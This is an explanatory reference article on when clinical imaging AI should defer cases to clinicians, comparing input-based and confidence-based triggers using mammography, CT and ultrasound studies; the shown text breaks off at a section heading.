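# Abstaining on untrustworthy inputs or on uncertain outputs in clinical AI

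## The two kinds of trigger and the errors they are meant to catch

A clinical AI system defers, or abstains, when it passes a case to a clinician instead of giving a decision. It can do so for two kinds of reason. Something may be wrong or unfamiliar about the input, for example because the image came from a scanner that the developers never tested, the patient moved, or the image shows the wrong part of the body. Or the image may be ordinary but the model's output uncertain. A deferral rule has to start from one of these reasons, and it can miss errors that a rule based on the other would catch. Both kinds of rule also defer cases that the system would have got right, which takes up clinicians' time.

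The idea of letting a model abstain is older than medical AI. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a test of vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) on brain scans, traces it to the "reject option" of C. K. Chow, who studied in the 1950s how a character-recognition system should trade errors against refusals. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued for bringing it into medicine. They thought a model should have some equivalent of a doctor asking a colleague about an unusual case. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

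### One mammogram, two places to stop it

At a routine breast screening, a scanner takes X-ray images of a woman's breasts and stores them as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the pixels and a DICOM header, which contains structured data such as the scanner's maker and model, its software version and the exposure settings. Together with the name of the site, these entries give the image's provenance, the record of where it came from. The AI model takes the pixels and returns a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher for more suspicious images. If the score is above a chosen threshold, called the operating point, the system calls the exam positive and the woman comes back for further tests. The share of women called back is the recall rate. If the operating point is 0.30 and this woman's exam scores 0.12, the system reports it as normal.

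An input trigger could have stopped the exam before the model produced a score. The simplest kind compares the image header with a list of accepted manufacturers. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a briefing from NICE, England's health technology assessor, gives such a list for ProFound AI: FujiFilm, GE, Hologic, Siemens and Philips for ordinary digital mammograms, but only GE, Hologic and Siemens for tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered picture of the breast. A rule that enforced this list would defer a tomosynthesis exam from a FujiFilm machine, whatever score the model would have given it.

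A confidence trigger acts afterwards, on the score. The simplest kind uses the margin, which is the distance between the score and the operating point. Here the margin is 0.18. A rule that defers every exam with a margin below 0.10 would not defer this exam, but it would send one that scored 0.27 to a radiologist.

Systems roughly like this are in use. The product register Grand Challenge lists one from the Berlin company Vara that takes DICOM mammograms as input and whose outputs include a model score and a triage recommendation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that European certification now allows the system to close exams it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other exam. This is a one-sided confidence trigger, because the system may decide alone only on exams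 it classifies as clearly normal. Vara also monitors inputs. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, its monitoring layer sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in mammography hardware. Vara itself names new hardware, new sites and a changing screening population as reasons why performance can drift. Tracking a site's hardware is a looser safeguard than an input trigger, which has to hold back individual exams.

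### Definitions

Let x be the image, h its header and f(x) the model's output. An input trigger is a function a(x, h) that equals 1 when the system should defer and 0 otherwise. A confidence trigger is a function b(f(x)) with the same two values. A wrong decision is a *silent* error when a and b both equal 0, so that nothing marks the case as doubtful.

Researchers usually split the confidence trigger into a confidence score and a threshold. In the notation of *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), a function g gives each prediction a confidence score, and the system accepts the prediction if g(x) is at least some threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. A common choice for g is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities at the network's output. For a two-way decision with an operating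 point of 0.5, this ranks cases exactly as the margin does. Screening models often use operating points far from 0.5, where the two rankings differ. With an operating point of 0.05, an exam that scores 0.06 has a maximum probability of 0.94, which looks nearly certain, but the decision is to recall the woman, and a small drop in the score would reverse it.

Kompa and colleagues set the threshold for deferral by assigning penalties: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α, somewhere in between, for a deferral. If the model has probability p of being right on a case, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should defer whenever 1 − p is greater than α. With α at 0.05, it defers whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. The rule gives a missed cancer and a needless recall the same penalty, which no screening programme would do, and it works only if p is a true probability.

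One family of scores does not fit neatly into either definition. Before a network produces class probabilities, it turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and a trigger can measure how far these lie from the features of known images. This reference counts such distances as input triggers because they measure how unfamiliar the image is, even though the features come from inside the model.

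### Familiar or unfamiliar, confident or unsure

Most exams in a working clinic are familiar to the model and get a confident output, which is usually right. When it is wrong, the error is the hardest kind to catch, because neither trigger fires. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) gives examples from CT scans of lung nodules, where the test images came from the same source as the training images. Malignant nodules were typically small, bright and round. The classifier confidently misclassified a malignant nodule that was larger, darker and looser in shape, like a benign one.

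Confidence triggers are meant to catch uncertain outputs on familiar images. For example, a chest radiograph from the hospital's usual machine might show a faint shadow and receive a score close to the operating point. An input trigger would not flag this image.

A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. Bungert and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier without images from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, and then tested it on images from that centre. Some of the centre's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and they lay deep among the benign lesions in the model's feature space. The model classified them as benign with high confidence. A rule that checked the site of origin would have deferred these images, but it would also have deferred every image from the centre that the model classified correctly.

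Last, an image can be unfamiliar and the model unsure of it, in which case either trigger will catch it. Kompa and colleagues gave the example of situs inversus, in which a patient's organs are mirrored. They wrote that a model that locates organs on an MRI scan would be highly uncertain about such a patient. More generally, they expected that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty for inputs outside the range of its training data. If models reliably did this, nobody would need input triggers, because the confidence trigger would catch every unfamiliar image. Much of the disagreement over the two approaches is about how often models do this, and the lesions from New York are a reason to doubt that they do it reliably.

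### How images and patients change

An input can be unfamiliar in several ways. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted them using three variables: Y is the disease, Z is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X is the image, an imperfect measurement of Z. A shift occurs when one of the links between these variables differs between the setting where the developers trained the model and the one where a hospital uses it.

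An acquisition shift changes how anatomy appears in the image, P(X|Z), but not the patients' disease. New scanners, resolutions and protocols all cause this kind of shift, as did a software update in Aberdeen that tripled the recall rate of a mammography AI. Castro and colleagues describe a team that develops a prostate cancer model on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of younger men, and then deploys it on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The patients also differ, which Castro and colleagues call a population shift, and the two shifts together may lead the model to learn wrongly that image quality predicts cancer. Acquisition shift is the easiest kind for an input trigger to catch, because the image header often records the change.

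Bungert and colleagues use the term "corruption shift" for blur, noise and bad exposure. A blurred image can have a normal header, so the trigger has to examine the pixels. In their tests, brightening an image made a malignant skin lesion look smoother and paler, like a benign one. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports a considerable drop in performance when a simulated clinic received only images of insufficient quality. It adds that clinics may not routinely assess image quality, in which case nobody would notice the problem.

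The disease itself can also take a form that was missing from the training data. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift, a change in P(Z|Y). A list of approved scanners can't catch it, because the scanner is the same, the image is sharp and the header is in order. A distance in feature space might catch it if the new form's features differ from those in the training data. When Bungert and colleagues held back certain subtypes of skin lesion from training, however, the model misclassified the held-back benign lesions because they had the rough surface and irregular outline of the malignant lesions it had been trained on.

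Prevalence shift, a change in P(Y), is not visible in any single image, so an input trigger that checks one exam at a time cannot detect it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* shows how much prevalence can differ between sources. In its test set from Duke University, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. Suppose the correct probability of cancer for a mass is 0.90 at Duke's rate. The odds are 9 to 1, and Duke's base odds are 36 to 42, so the image multiplies the odds by 10.5. Applying the same factor to Emory's base odds of 27 to 76 gives a probability of about 0.79. A model that still reports 0.90 for the same image at Emory is overconfident, and a confidence trigger would rely on that incorrect probability.

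Castro and colleagues also list annotation shift, where two centres would label the same image differently. This shift changes what counts as an error.

### Why calibration does not prevent silent errors

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. A calibrated model can still make silent errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 exams, about 50 of its answers will be wrong. All of those errors will be silent if the system accepts every answer with confidence above 90%.

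A model can be perfectly calibrated and still produce confidence scores that are useless for deferral. If it is right 92% of the time and assigns 92% confidence to every case, no threshold separates its errors from its successes. A confidence trigger needs *ranking*, meaning that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that calibration and ranking are independent, and that a hospital that only wants to defer the least certain fifth of its cases can set the cut-off on validation data without calibrated scores.

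Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, used a simulation to show that a poorly calibrated model's confidence scores can detect errors as well as a well-calibrated model's. They simulated two models that gave identical answers on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, and the second model's confidence was the same number compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both sets of scores detected errors equally well because compressing the scores doesn't change their order. Recalibrating a model by rescaling its scores therefore may not improve error detection. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found on a standard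 set of photographs that temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, clearly improved calibration but did not narrow the gap to an ideal ranking.

Calibration matters a great deal when somebody reads the number as a probability, as the cost rule above requires and as a radiologist might. It depends on the population as well as the model, so a calibration check at one hospital gives little assurance about the next. The same 2025 paper tested selective classifiers (classifiers that may abstain) under several kinds of shift, including cancer detection on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, and concluded that under shift they become "over-confidently wrong". Models that state their confidence in words or numbers can be badly miscalibrated even without shift. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of vision-language models on brain MRI in which the mean stated confidence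 on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

### Five exams and the measures

A hypothetical set of five exams can illustrate the measures used in the research. Ranked from most to least confident, the system's decisions on these exams are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the confidence threshold falls, the system accepts the decisions one at a time, in that order.

| Exams accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
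|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 2/5 |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives its own decision, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the system accepts the first four of five exams and defers the last, and the third exam is a silent error, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 1/4. Selective risk changes with the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without the coverage. A useless system can also have a low selective risk. According to Vara, around 97% of screening images turn out normal, so a program that called every exam normal would have a selective risk of about 3% at full coverage while finding no cancer.

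AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, summarizes risk across all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) computes it as the average of the last column, (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.197. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines before taking the area, which gives about 0.157 for the same five exams, so it is unwise to compare AURC values across papers without checking the formula. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk if coverage were chosen uniformly at random, which no hospital does.

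Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main yardstick for the field. Two years later Traub and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, criticized it. AURC counts an error near the top of the ranking again in every later row, and in the early rows it divides that error by very few cases. In the example, the error in third place contributes about 0.157 to the total and the one in fifth place 0.04. An error in first place would have contributed 0.457, more than eleven times as much as one in last place. The size of the penalty comes from small denominators and has no connection with harm to patients, though a clinician may not object to heavy penalties for confident errors. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC instead, which divides the accepted errors by *all* the cases at every step. Averaged over the same five rows, it gives 0.16, and an error in first place weighs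 five times as much as one in last. AUGRC estimates the average risk that a case ends as a silent error.

Failure-detection AUROC measures only how well confidence scores rank correct decisions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Three correct exam decisions and two wrong ones make six pairs. Five are in the right order, and the exception is the wrong decision ranked third, which sits above the correct one ranked fourth, so the AUROC is 5/6. Jaeger and colleagues point out that because the metric ignores the number of errors, a method that damages the classifier and adds obvious mistakes can score better on it.

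The measure applies to distances as well as confidence scores. Gogulapati trained a classifier on small everyday photographs and tested it on more of the same kind, with no shift. Maximum softmax probability reached a failure-detection AUROC of 0.923 and feature distance reached 0.822. Fusing distance with the confidence scores did worse than using the confidence scores alone. This is modest evidence, from one training run on one set of non-medical photographs, but it fits the logic of the four combinations, since unfamiliarity should do little to show which familiar images the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues complain that much of the research on detecting unfamiliar images scores methods on whether they separate outliers from ordinary images, regardless of whether the classifier erred on either.

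Triggers must be compared at the same deferral rate, because a trigger can catch more errors just by deferring more cases. A trigger that defers 20% of exams at random will catch about 20% of the errors. One that defers every exam will catch all of them, but its selective risk is undefined because there are no accepted cases to divide by.

The five exams show how combining triggers can appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose the exams ranked third and fourth came from a scanner with new software, and an input trigger defers both, catching one error and sending back one sound case. A confidence trigger that defers only the fifth exam catches the other error. Together the triggers catch twice as many errors as either does alone, but they defer three exams. If the confidence trigger alone were allowed three deferrals, it would defer the bottom three exams and also catch both errors, so the input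 trigger has added nothing. The input trigger does help if the faulty exam from the altered scanner is instead ranked first, where the model's confidence is highest. The confidence trigger would then have to defer all five exams to catch it, while the input trigger would still defer only two.

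## Letting AI decide only when confident: Dutch breast screening

The Netherlands invites women between 50 and 75 for a mammogram about every two years, and two radiologists read each exam. Each radiologist independently gives each breast a category from BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). Categories 1 and 2 mean no finding or a benign one, 4 and 5 mean a suspicious one, and 0 means the images are inconclusive. A 0, 4 or 5 leads to a recall. If the two radiologists disagree, one looks again and may ask a third to decide. In 2024 the programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 2.3% of them and found cancer in 0.72%.

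That is a lot of reading for few cancers. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center asked whether AI could take over part of it when confident. The model gives every exam a malignancy score and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the exam as usual, whatever the score. Otherwise, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. Vara's system may only close normal exams, but this one could also recall a woman without any radiologist looking at her images.

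The test used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, all taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*. The exams included 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers ran the model on the stored images and, when it deferred, used the decision the radiologists had made at the time.

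### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

The model first uses one network to mark suspicious regions, then a second to give each region a probability of malignancy, and finally combines the regions into an exam score from 1 to 100. The team measured uncertainty only at the second step and compared eight ways to measure it. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and records how much the outputs vary. Others used the output probability itself. The team calculated uncertainty over either all the suspicious regions or only the most suspicious one.

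The best of the eight was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p of malignancy, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If five runs of the network give a region the probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, the mean is 0.10 and the entropy is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47. A mean of 0.02 gives an entropy of 0.14, and a mean of 0.50 gives the maximum, 1. Entropy is calculated from the mean, so it does not measure disagreement between the runs. If all five runs return 0.50, their variance is zero but the entropy is still 1, because 0.50 makes both classes equally likely.

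With only two classes, H depends only on how far p lies from 0.5. It therefore ranks regions exactly as the maximum softmax probability would, and a threshold on H is equivalent to a band of probabilities. For example, if the system defers whenever H exceeds 0.70, it defers every exam whose worst region has a mean probability between about 0.19 and 0.81. Verboom wanted a separate measure partly because neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes their probabilities a poor guide to certainty, so it is a little odd that the winning measure is itself a function of the probability. Overconfidence need not make the measure less useful if it leaves the ranking unchanged, as in the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues.

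The uncertainties published in the RSNA release's examples differ from what the formula gives for the exam scores. An exam with a score of 30 has a published uncertainty of 0.57, but H(0.30) is 0.88. A region probability of about 0.13 would give 0.57, so the exam score and the region probability are evidently on different scales. The calculation above illustrates the formula but does not reproduce the study's values.

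Including every suspicious region did not work better, although Verboom had expected it to, she told the *American Journal of Managed Care* in *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025). An earlier test had suggested that simple measures would be enough. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared entropy with the variance between randomly thinned versions of a network on 6,477 suspicious regions. At the radiologists' specificity (the share of harmless regions that they correctly passed over), the network caught 92.1% of the malignant regions overall. Among the half of regions it was most certain about, it caught 97.1% of the malignant ones when certainty was measured by entropy and 96.9% when it was measured by variance.

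### What the radiologists no longer had to read

The strategy needs two thresholds, one for the malignancy score and one for uncertainty. The researchers split the women into two equal groups. In the first group, they searched for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while keeping cancer detection at least as high as with double reading and recalls no higher. They then applied that pair to the second group, with the following results.

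| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Hybrid with entropy | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | similar, by design |
| Radiologists read only the highest AI scores | 91.1% | similar, by design | similar, by design |

The last row shows the more conventional way to save work, in which the AI clears the exams with the lowest scores and radiologists read the rest. This saved only 8.9% of the reading. The hybrid saved more, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from its use of entropy, because its AI could also recall patients. A confident recall could find a cancer that the radiologists missed, making up for one that the AI missed. An AI that can only clear exams cannot make up for the cancers it clears, which limits how many exams it can clear under a rule that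 allows no loss of detection.

Across all exams, the model performed worse than even a single radiologist. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports an overall AUC of 0.92, meaning that an exam with cancer scored higher than one without in 92% of random pairs. At the specificity of double reading, the model found 61.6% of cancers, against 72.3% for the two radiologists. (The 72.3% looks low given 332 screen-detected and only 34 interval cancers, presumably because some of the exams date from a round before the one that found the cancer and count as misses.) The model could decide 38% of the exams without a measurable loss in performance only because the entropy threshold separated the exams it handled well from the ones it didn't. Its AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. On the exams it was certain about,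 its sensitivity of 85.4% was not significantly different from the radiologists' 88.9%.

Verboom told Allegretto, for *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI deferred because it was uncertain. Cancer was about equally common in the two groups, at 9.8 per 1,000 certain exams and 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones. Double reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams overall and 88.9% of the cancers in the certain group. From these published rates, it found roughly 64% of the cancers in the deferred exams. The deferred group had a higher proportion of younger women and of women with dense breasts, which are harder to read on a mammogram.

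### The missed cancer

Under the hybrid strategy, the AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found. A 52-year-old woman had calcifications in her right breast, tiny deposits of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. The first radiologist scored the breast 1, the second scored it 4, and arbitration led to a recall. The diagnosis was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. The model gave the exam a score of 30, too low for a recall, and its uncertainty of 0.57 was low enough for the AI's decision to stand. AI alone would also have missed two invasive cancers with scores of 40 and 44, but the hybrid strategy would have sent those exams to radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98.

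An input trigger based on scanner or site would not have flagged the 52-year-old's exam, because it came from the same unit and the same make of machine as all the others. The exam was one of the confident errors on familiar images, which neither an input trigger nor an uncertainty trigger catches.

The figure of one missed cancer also undercounts the AI's silent errors, because the researchers counted only cancers that the radiologists had found and the AI would have cleared, not those that both missed. The model was certain about some 7,900 of the roughly 20,700 exams in the test half, and these included about 77 cancers. At a sensitivity of 85.4%, it would miss about 11 of the 77, while double reading missed about nine. (The exact number depends on the score threshold, since the 85.4% applies at the radiologists' specificity.) The strategy therefore does little harm compared with current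 practice, but the AI would still miss around a seventh of the cancers in the exams it is certain about.

A count of one such miss is also little evidence on which to base a national programme. It is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to between five and six per 20,700 exams. At the upper end, a programme the size of the Dutch one in 2024 would send home about 235 women a year whose cancers double reading would have found.

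The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom thought radiologists should perhaps review these, partly because somebody has to explain to the woman why she was called back. That would add little work. 19% of the 23.6 recalls per 1,000 exams is about 4.5 exams, so the share that radiologists read would rise from 61.9% to about 62.3%. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025) quotes the study's suggestion of such a variant, in which the AI would read alone only when the score is low and certainty is high, and radiologists would read everything else. Vara uses the same one-sided trigger.

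### Whether the model was a commercial product

Reports differ on whose model this was. Hall (2025), in *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?*, names Transpara, a product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, and Allegretto also credits ScreenPoint. But both articles print the rates per 1,000 as percentages, which would mean recalling nearly a quarter of all women, so readers should treat their details with some caution.

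The evidence that this was a research model is stronger. Verboom told AJMC that the team's model performs worse than state-of-the-art ones because the team needed room to experiment, and she told RSNA that she hoped commercial products would adopt uncertainty measures. The model also does worse than one radiologist, which is unlikely for a leading product. The confusion has two likely sources. In the 2024 test, the team used a commercial algorithm to find suspicious regions and its own network to classify them, and the later model may have inherited that first step. Also, Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* describes a different study from the same hospital, which used ScreenPoint's AI on 42,000 scans from the same region.

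The 38% figure comes from applying an entropy threshold to one mediocre research model, so it may not hold for other models. The authors expect a better model to save more work, which is plausible, but they did not test one.

### One screening unit and one make of scanner

All the exams came from one of the Dutch programme's 71 screening units, in Utrecht, and from one family of scanners, the Hologic-Lorad Selenia. The researchers split the data by patient, so no woman appeared in both halves, but they did not hold out any site, scanner or period. Both halves therefore contain the same mixture of machines, years and radiographers.

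This seriously limits the comparison between triggers, because an input trigger checking the scanner's maker would never have fired in this study. The study therefore cannot show whether the entropy rule makes such a check unnecessary. The thresholds also depend on the scale of the model's scores, which can shift when a scanner changes, as it did in Aberdeen. If new images pushed the region probabilities away from 0.5 in either direction, entropy would fall and the system would defer fewer exams just when it had become less reliable.

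Even on familiar images, the uncertainty estimate doesn't account for lesions that the region detector misses. The team left the detector out of the estimate because it ran at very high sensitivity and seldom missed a lesion. When it does miss one, the classifier doesn't receive it, and the entropy is calculated from some other part of the breast.

Because the study was retrospective, the radiologists' recorded decisions come from reading mostly easy exams, and nobody knows how they would read if the AI had removed the clearest cases. Reading 38% fewer exams would also save less than 38% of the reading time if the remaining exams are the slower ones. According to Hall, the team plans a prospective study of 84,000 women in the Netherlands, which could answer both questions.

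### Learning when to defer

The entropy rule defers exams when the model is unsure, even if radiologists do no better on them. An older system, CoDoC, compares the model with clinicians directly. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic model and uses only its score. It learns from past cases that record the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

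For every score, CoDoC estimates what the system would gain by deferring to radiologists. Below the operating point, the AI classifies the case as normal, so deferral helps only if it catches a cancer and harms only if it leads to the recall of a healthy woman. Suppose a band of scores just below the operating point contains 2% of all cancers and 5% of all healthy women, and radiologists recall 70% of those cancers and 4% of those healthy women. Deferring the band raises sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.2 points, which is worthwhile if the two count equally. Much lower down, a band might contain 0.1% of the cancers and 30% of the healthy women. If radiologists recalled 70% of those cancers and 1% of those healthy women, deferral would raise sensitivity by 0.07 points and lower specificity by 0.3, so the AI should decide these cases. A parameter λ sets the relative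 weight of sensitivity and specificity. Because past cases with cancer are scarce, CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large tuning sets but helped with a small one.

On mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC with deferral to double reading found 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading alone, but its specificity was about one percentage point lower. At another setting, it roughly matched double reading's sensitivity, raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, and cut human reads per case from 2.1 to 0.7. These results are also retrospective.

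Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Three gained between 1.7 and 5.0 points of specificity, but the two most accurate gained nothing. To test whether CoDoC was at fault, the team fitted up to ten separate deferral bands directly to the test data, which gave the rule an unfair advantage, and still found hardly any improvement. Both products were better than the radiologists overall, and their scores barely helped identify the cases where a radiologist would have done better, so a confidence trigger that uses only the score cannot solve the problem.

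Dvijotham and colleagues also tested a mammography model on an American population that was not in its training data. The model's accuracy fell, but CoDoC, retuned on 8,783 local exams (139 with cancer), still improved specificity by 3.2 points over a single radiologist, with 55% fewer reads. The deferral rule can therefore adapt to a new site once someone has recognized that the site is new and collected outcomes there.

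Other methods build deferral into the classifier by adding an output class, "defer", and penalizing both errors and deferrals during training. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two such methods with five uncertainty measures for detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. With the two learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after about 15% of images were deferred for one method and 40% for the other. One of them had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

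Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur did little harm. Under noise, only two uncertainty methods, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network, still worked as intended. Both treat the network's weights as uncertain and compare predictions across plausible versions of them. Monte Carlo dropout did badly even on clean images, so the uncertainty measures came out ahead, but not all of them. They also tried real photographs from a camera absent from the training data. Every model classified these so poorly that testing deferral made no sense. A rule that checked the camera would have sent all of them back and lost few useful predictions.

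### Agreement among five models

Hospitals often buy AI products that return an answer without a usable confidence score. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which a Stanford radiology group developed to supply a score from outside the product. Five separately built models perform the same task as the product, here finding bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product's answer. The physician can put more trust in the answer when agreement is high and has reason to look again when it is low.

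The group tested the monitor on over 2,900 scans, with one commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and one open-source model. In more than half the cases, agreement was high enough to raise confidence in the answer. In 4% of cases, the product was wrong and the monitor did not flag it. If that is a share of all cases, as the wording suggests, the monitor missed about 116 errors in 2,900 scans. Whether this is a good result depends on how often the product was wrong. For example, if it erred on 8% of scans, the monitor missed half the errors.

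Agreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of the five is wrong on 10% of scans, independently of the others and of the product. When the product is wrong, the chance that at least three of the five are also wrong is about 0.9%. If all six models learned from similar scans and tend to make the same mistakes, that chance can be far higher, and even unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the product is right. All six might well misread a scan from an unfamiliar machine in the same way. Stanford Medicine suggests that the monitor could help detect drift after a scanner change, but the reported test did not cover this.

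False alarms depended on how common bleeding was. For scans that showed bleeding, the monitor raised accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms below 1%. For scans without bleeding, the monitor had a net benefit at the prevalence found in an emergency department. In outpatient and ordinary inpatient settings, where bleeding is rarer, the burden of extra reviews outweighed the benefit.

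### How many cases to defer

Deferring too many cases takes up clinicians' time and can also lead to errors, because clinicians make mistakes too. Selective risk leaves out these mistakes because it ignores what happens to the deferred cases. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the MICCAI imaging conference in 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues include them in a measure called joint risk. This is the AI's errors on the cases it keeps plus the clinicians' errors on the deferred ones, as a share of all cases.

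A made-up example shows why this can have a minimum. 1,000 cases are sorted into five equal groups, from the AI's least certain to its most certain. The AI makes 60, 30, 16, 8 and 4 errors in these groups, and the doctors make 36, 24, 18, 14 and 12.

| Cases deferred | AI errors | Doctors' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| 200 | 58 | 36 | 94 |
| 400 | 28 | 60 | 88 |
| 600 | 12 | 78 | 90 |
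| 800 | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

The doctors are better than the AI overall, but the best arrangement defers only 400 cases to them, because they make more mistakes than the AI on the kinds of cases that remain.

Konuk and colleagues found this pattern in ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors had assessed each exam, and tissue analysis supplied the true diagnosis. Doctors and AI together did better than either alone, but their joint performance got worse when the AI referred more than an optimal number of cases to doctors. That optimum varied widely with the method used to measure the AI's confidence. On patients from familiar centres, one method did best when the AI kept 60% of cases, and another when it kept 95%.

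Such an optimum exists only if the AI is better than the clinicians on some group of cases that can be identified by its confidence. The Dutch figures show no clear sign of such a group. Even on the exams where the model was certain, its sensitivity was at best equal to that of two radiologists, so deferring more of those exams to radiologists would mainly have added reading time. Verboom's team therefore tried to minimize reading at equal performance rather than minimize errors.

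Konuk and colleagues held out whole hospitals and ultrasound devices, which the Utrecht study could not do. At two unseen hospitals, the plain network's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Its confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, with a failure-detection AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.73 at familiar hospitals. But the best threshold changed, and the joint system needed to defer more cases in unfamiliar settings. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the original validation data may not carry over, and they recommend collecting data at the new site to set it again.

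## A mammography software update that tripled the AI's recall rate

A threshold can stop working even though the hospital, the machines and the women being screened all stay the same. This happened in a test of Mia, a commercial mammography AI from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on three years of screening exams from NHS Grampian, the health board that serves Aberdeen. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues report that the AI's recall rate jumped on one machine after another, and that they traced the jumps to an entry in the image headers.

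The data covered 55,916 screens of women aged roughly 50 to 70 between April 2016 and March 2019, and the screening service had found cancer in 450 of them. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and nobody knew of any difference between the machines when the study began. Kheiron ran Mia on the stored images without access to the outcomes, and academic researchers analysed the results in a workspace that the company could not enter. Mia scores each exam from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a threshold, which Kheiron had fixed beforehand at 0.1117. Because the exams were old, Mia's recommendations did not affect any woman's care.

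### A good ranking at the wrong operating point

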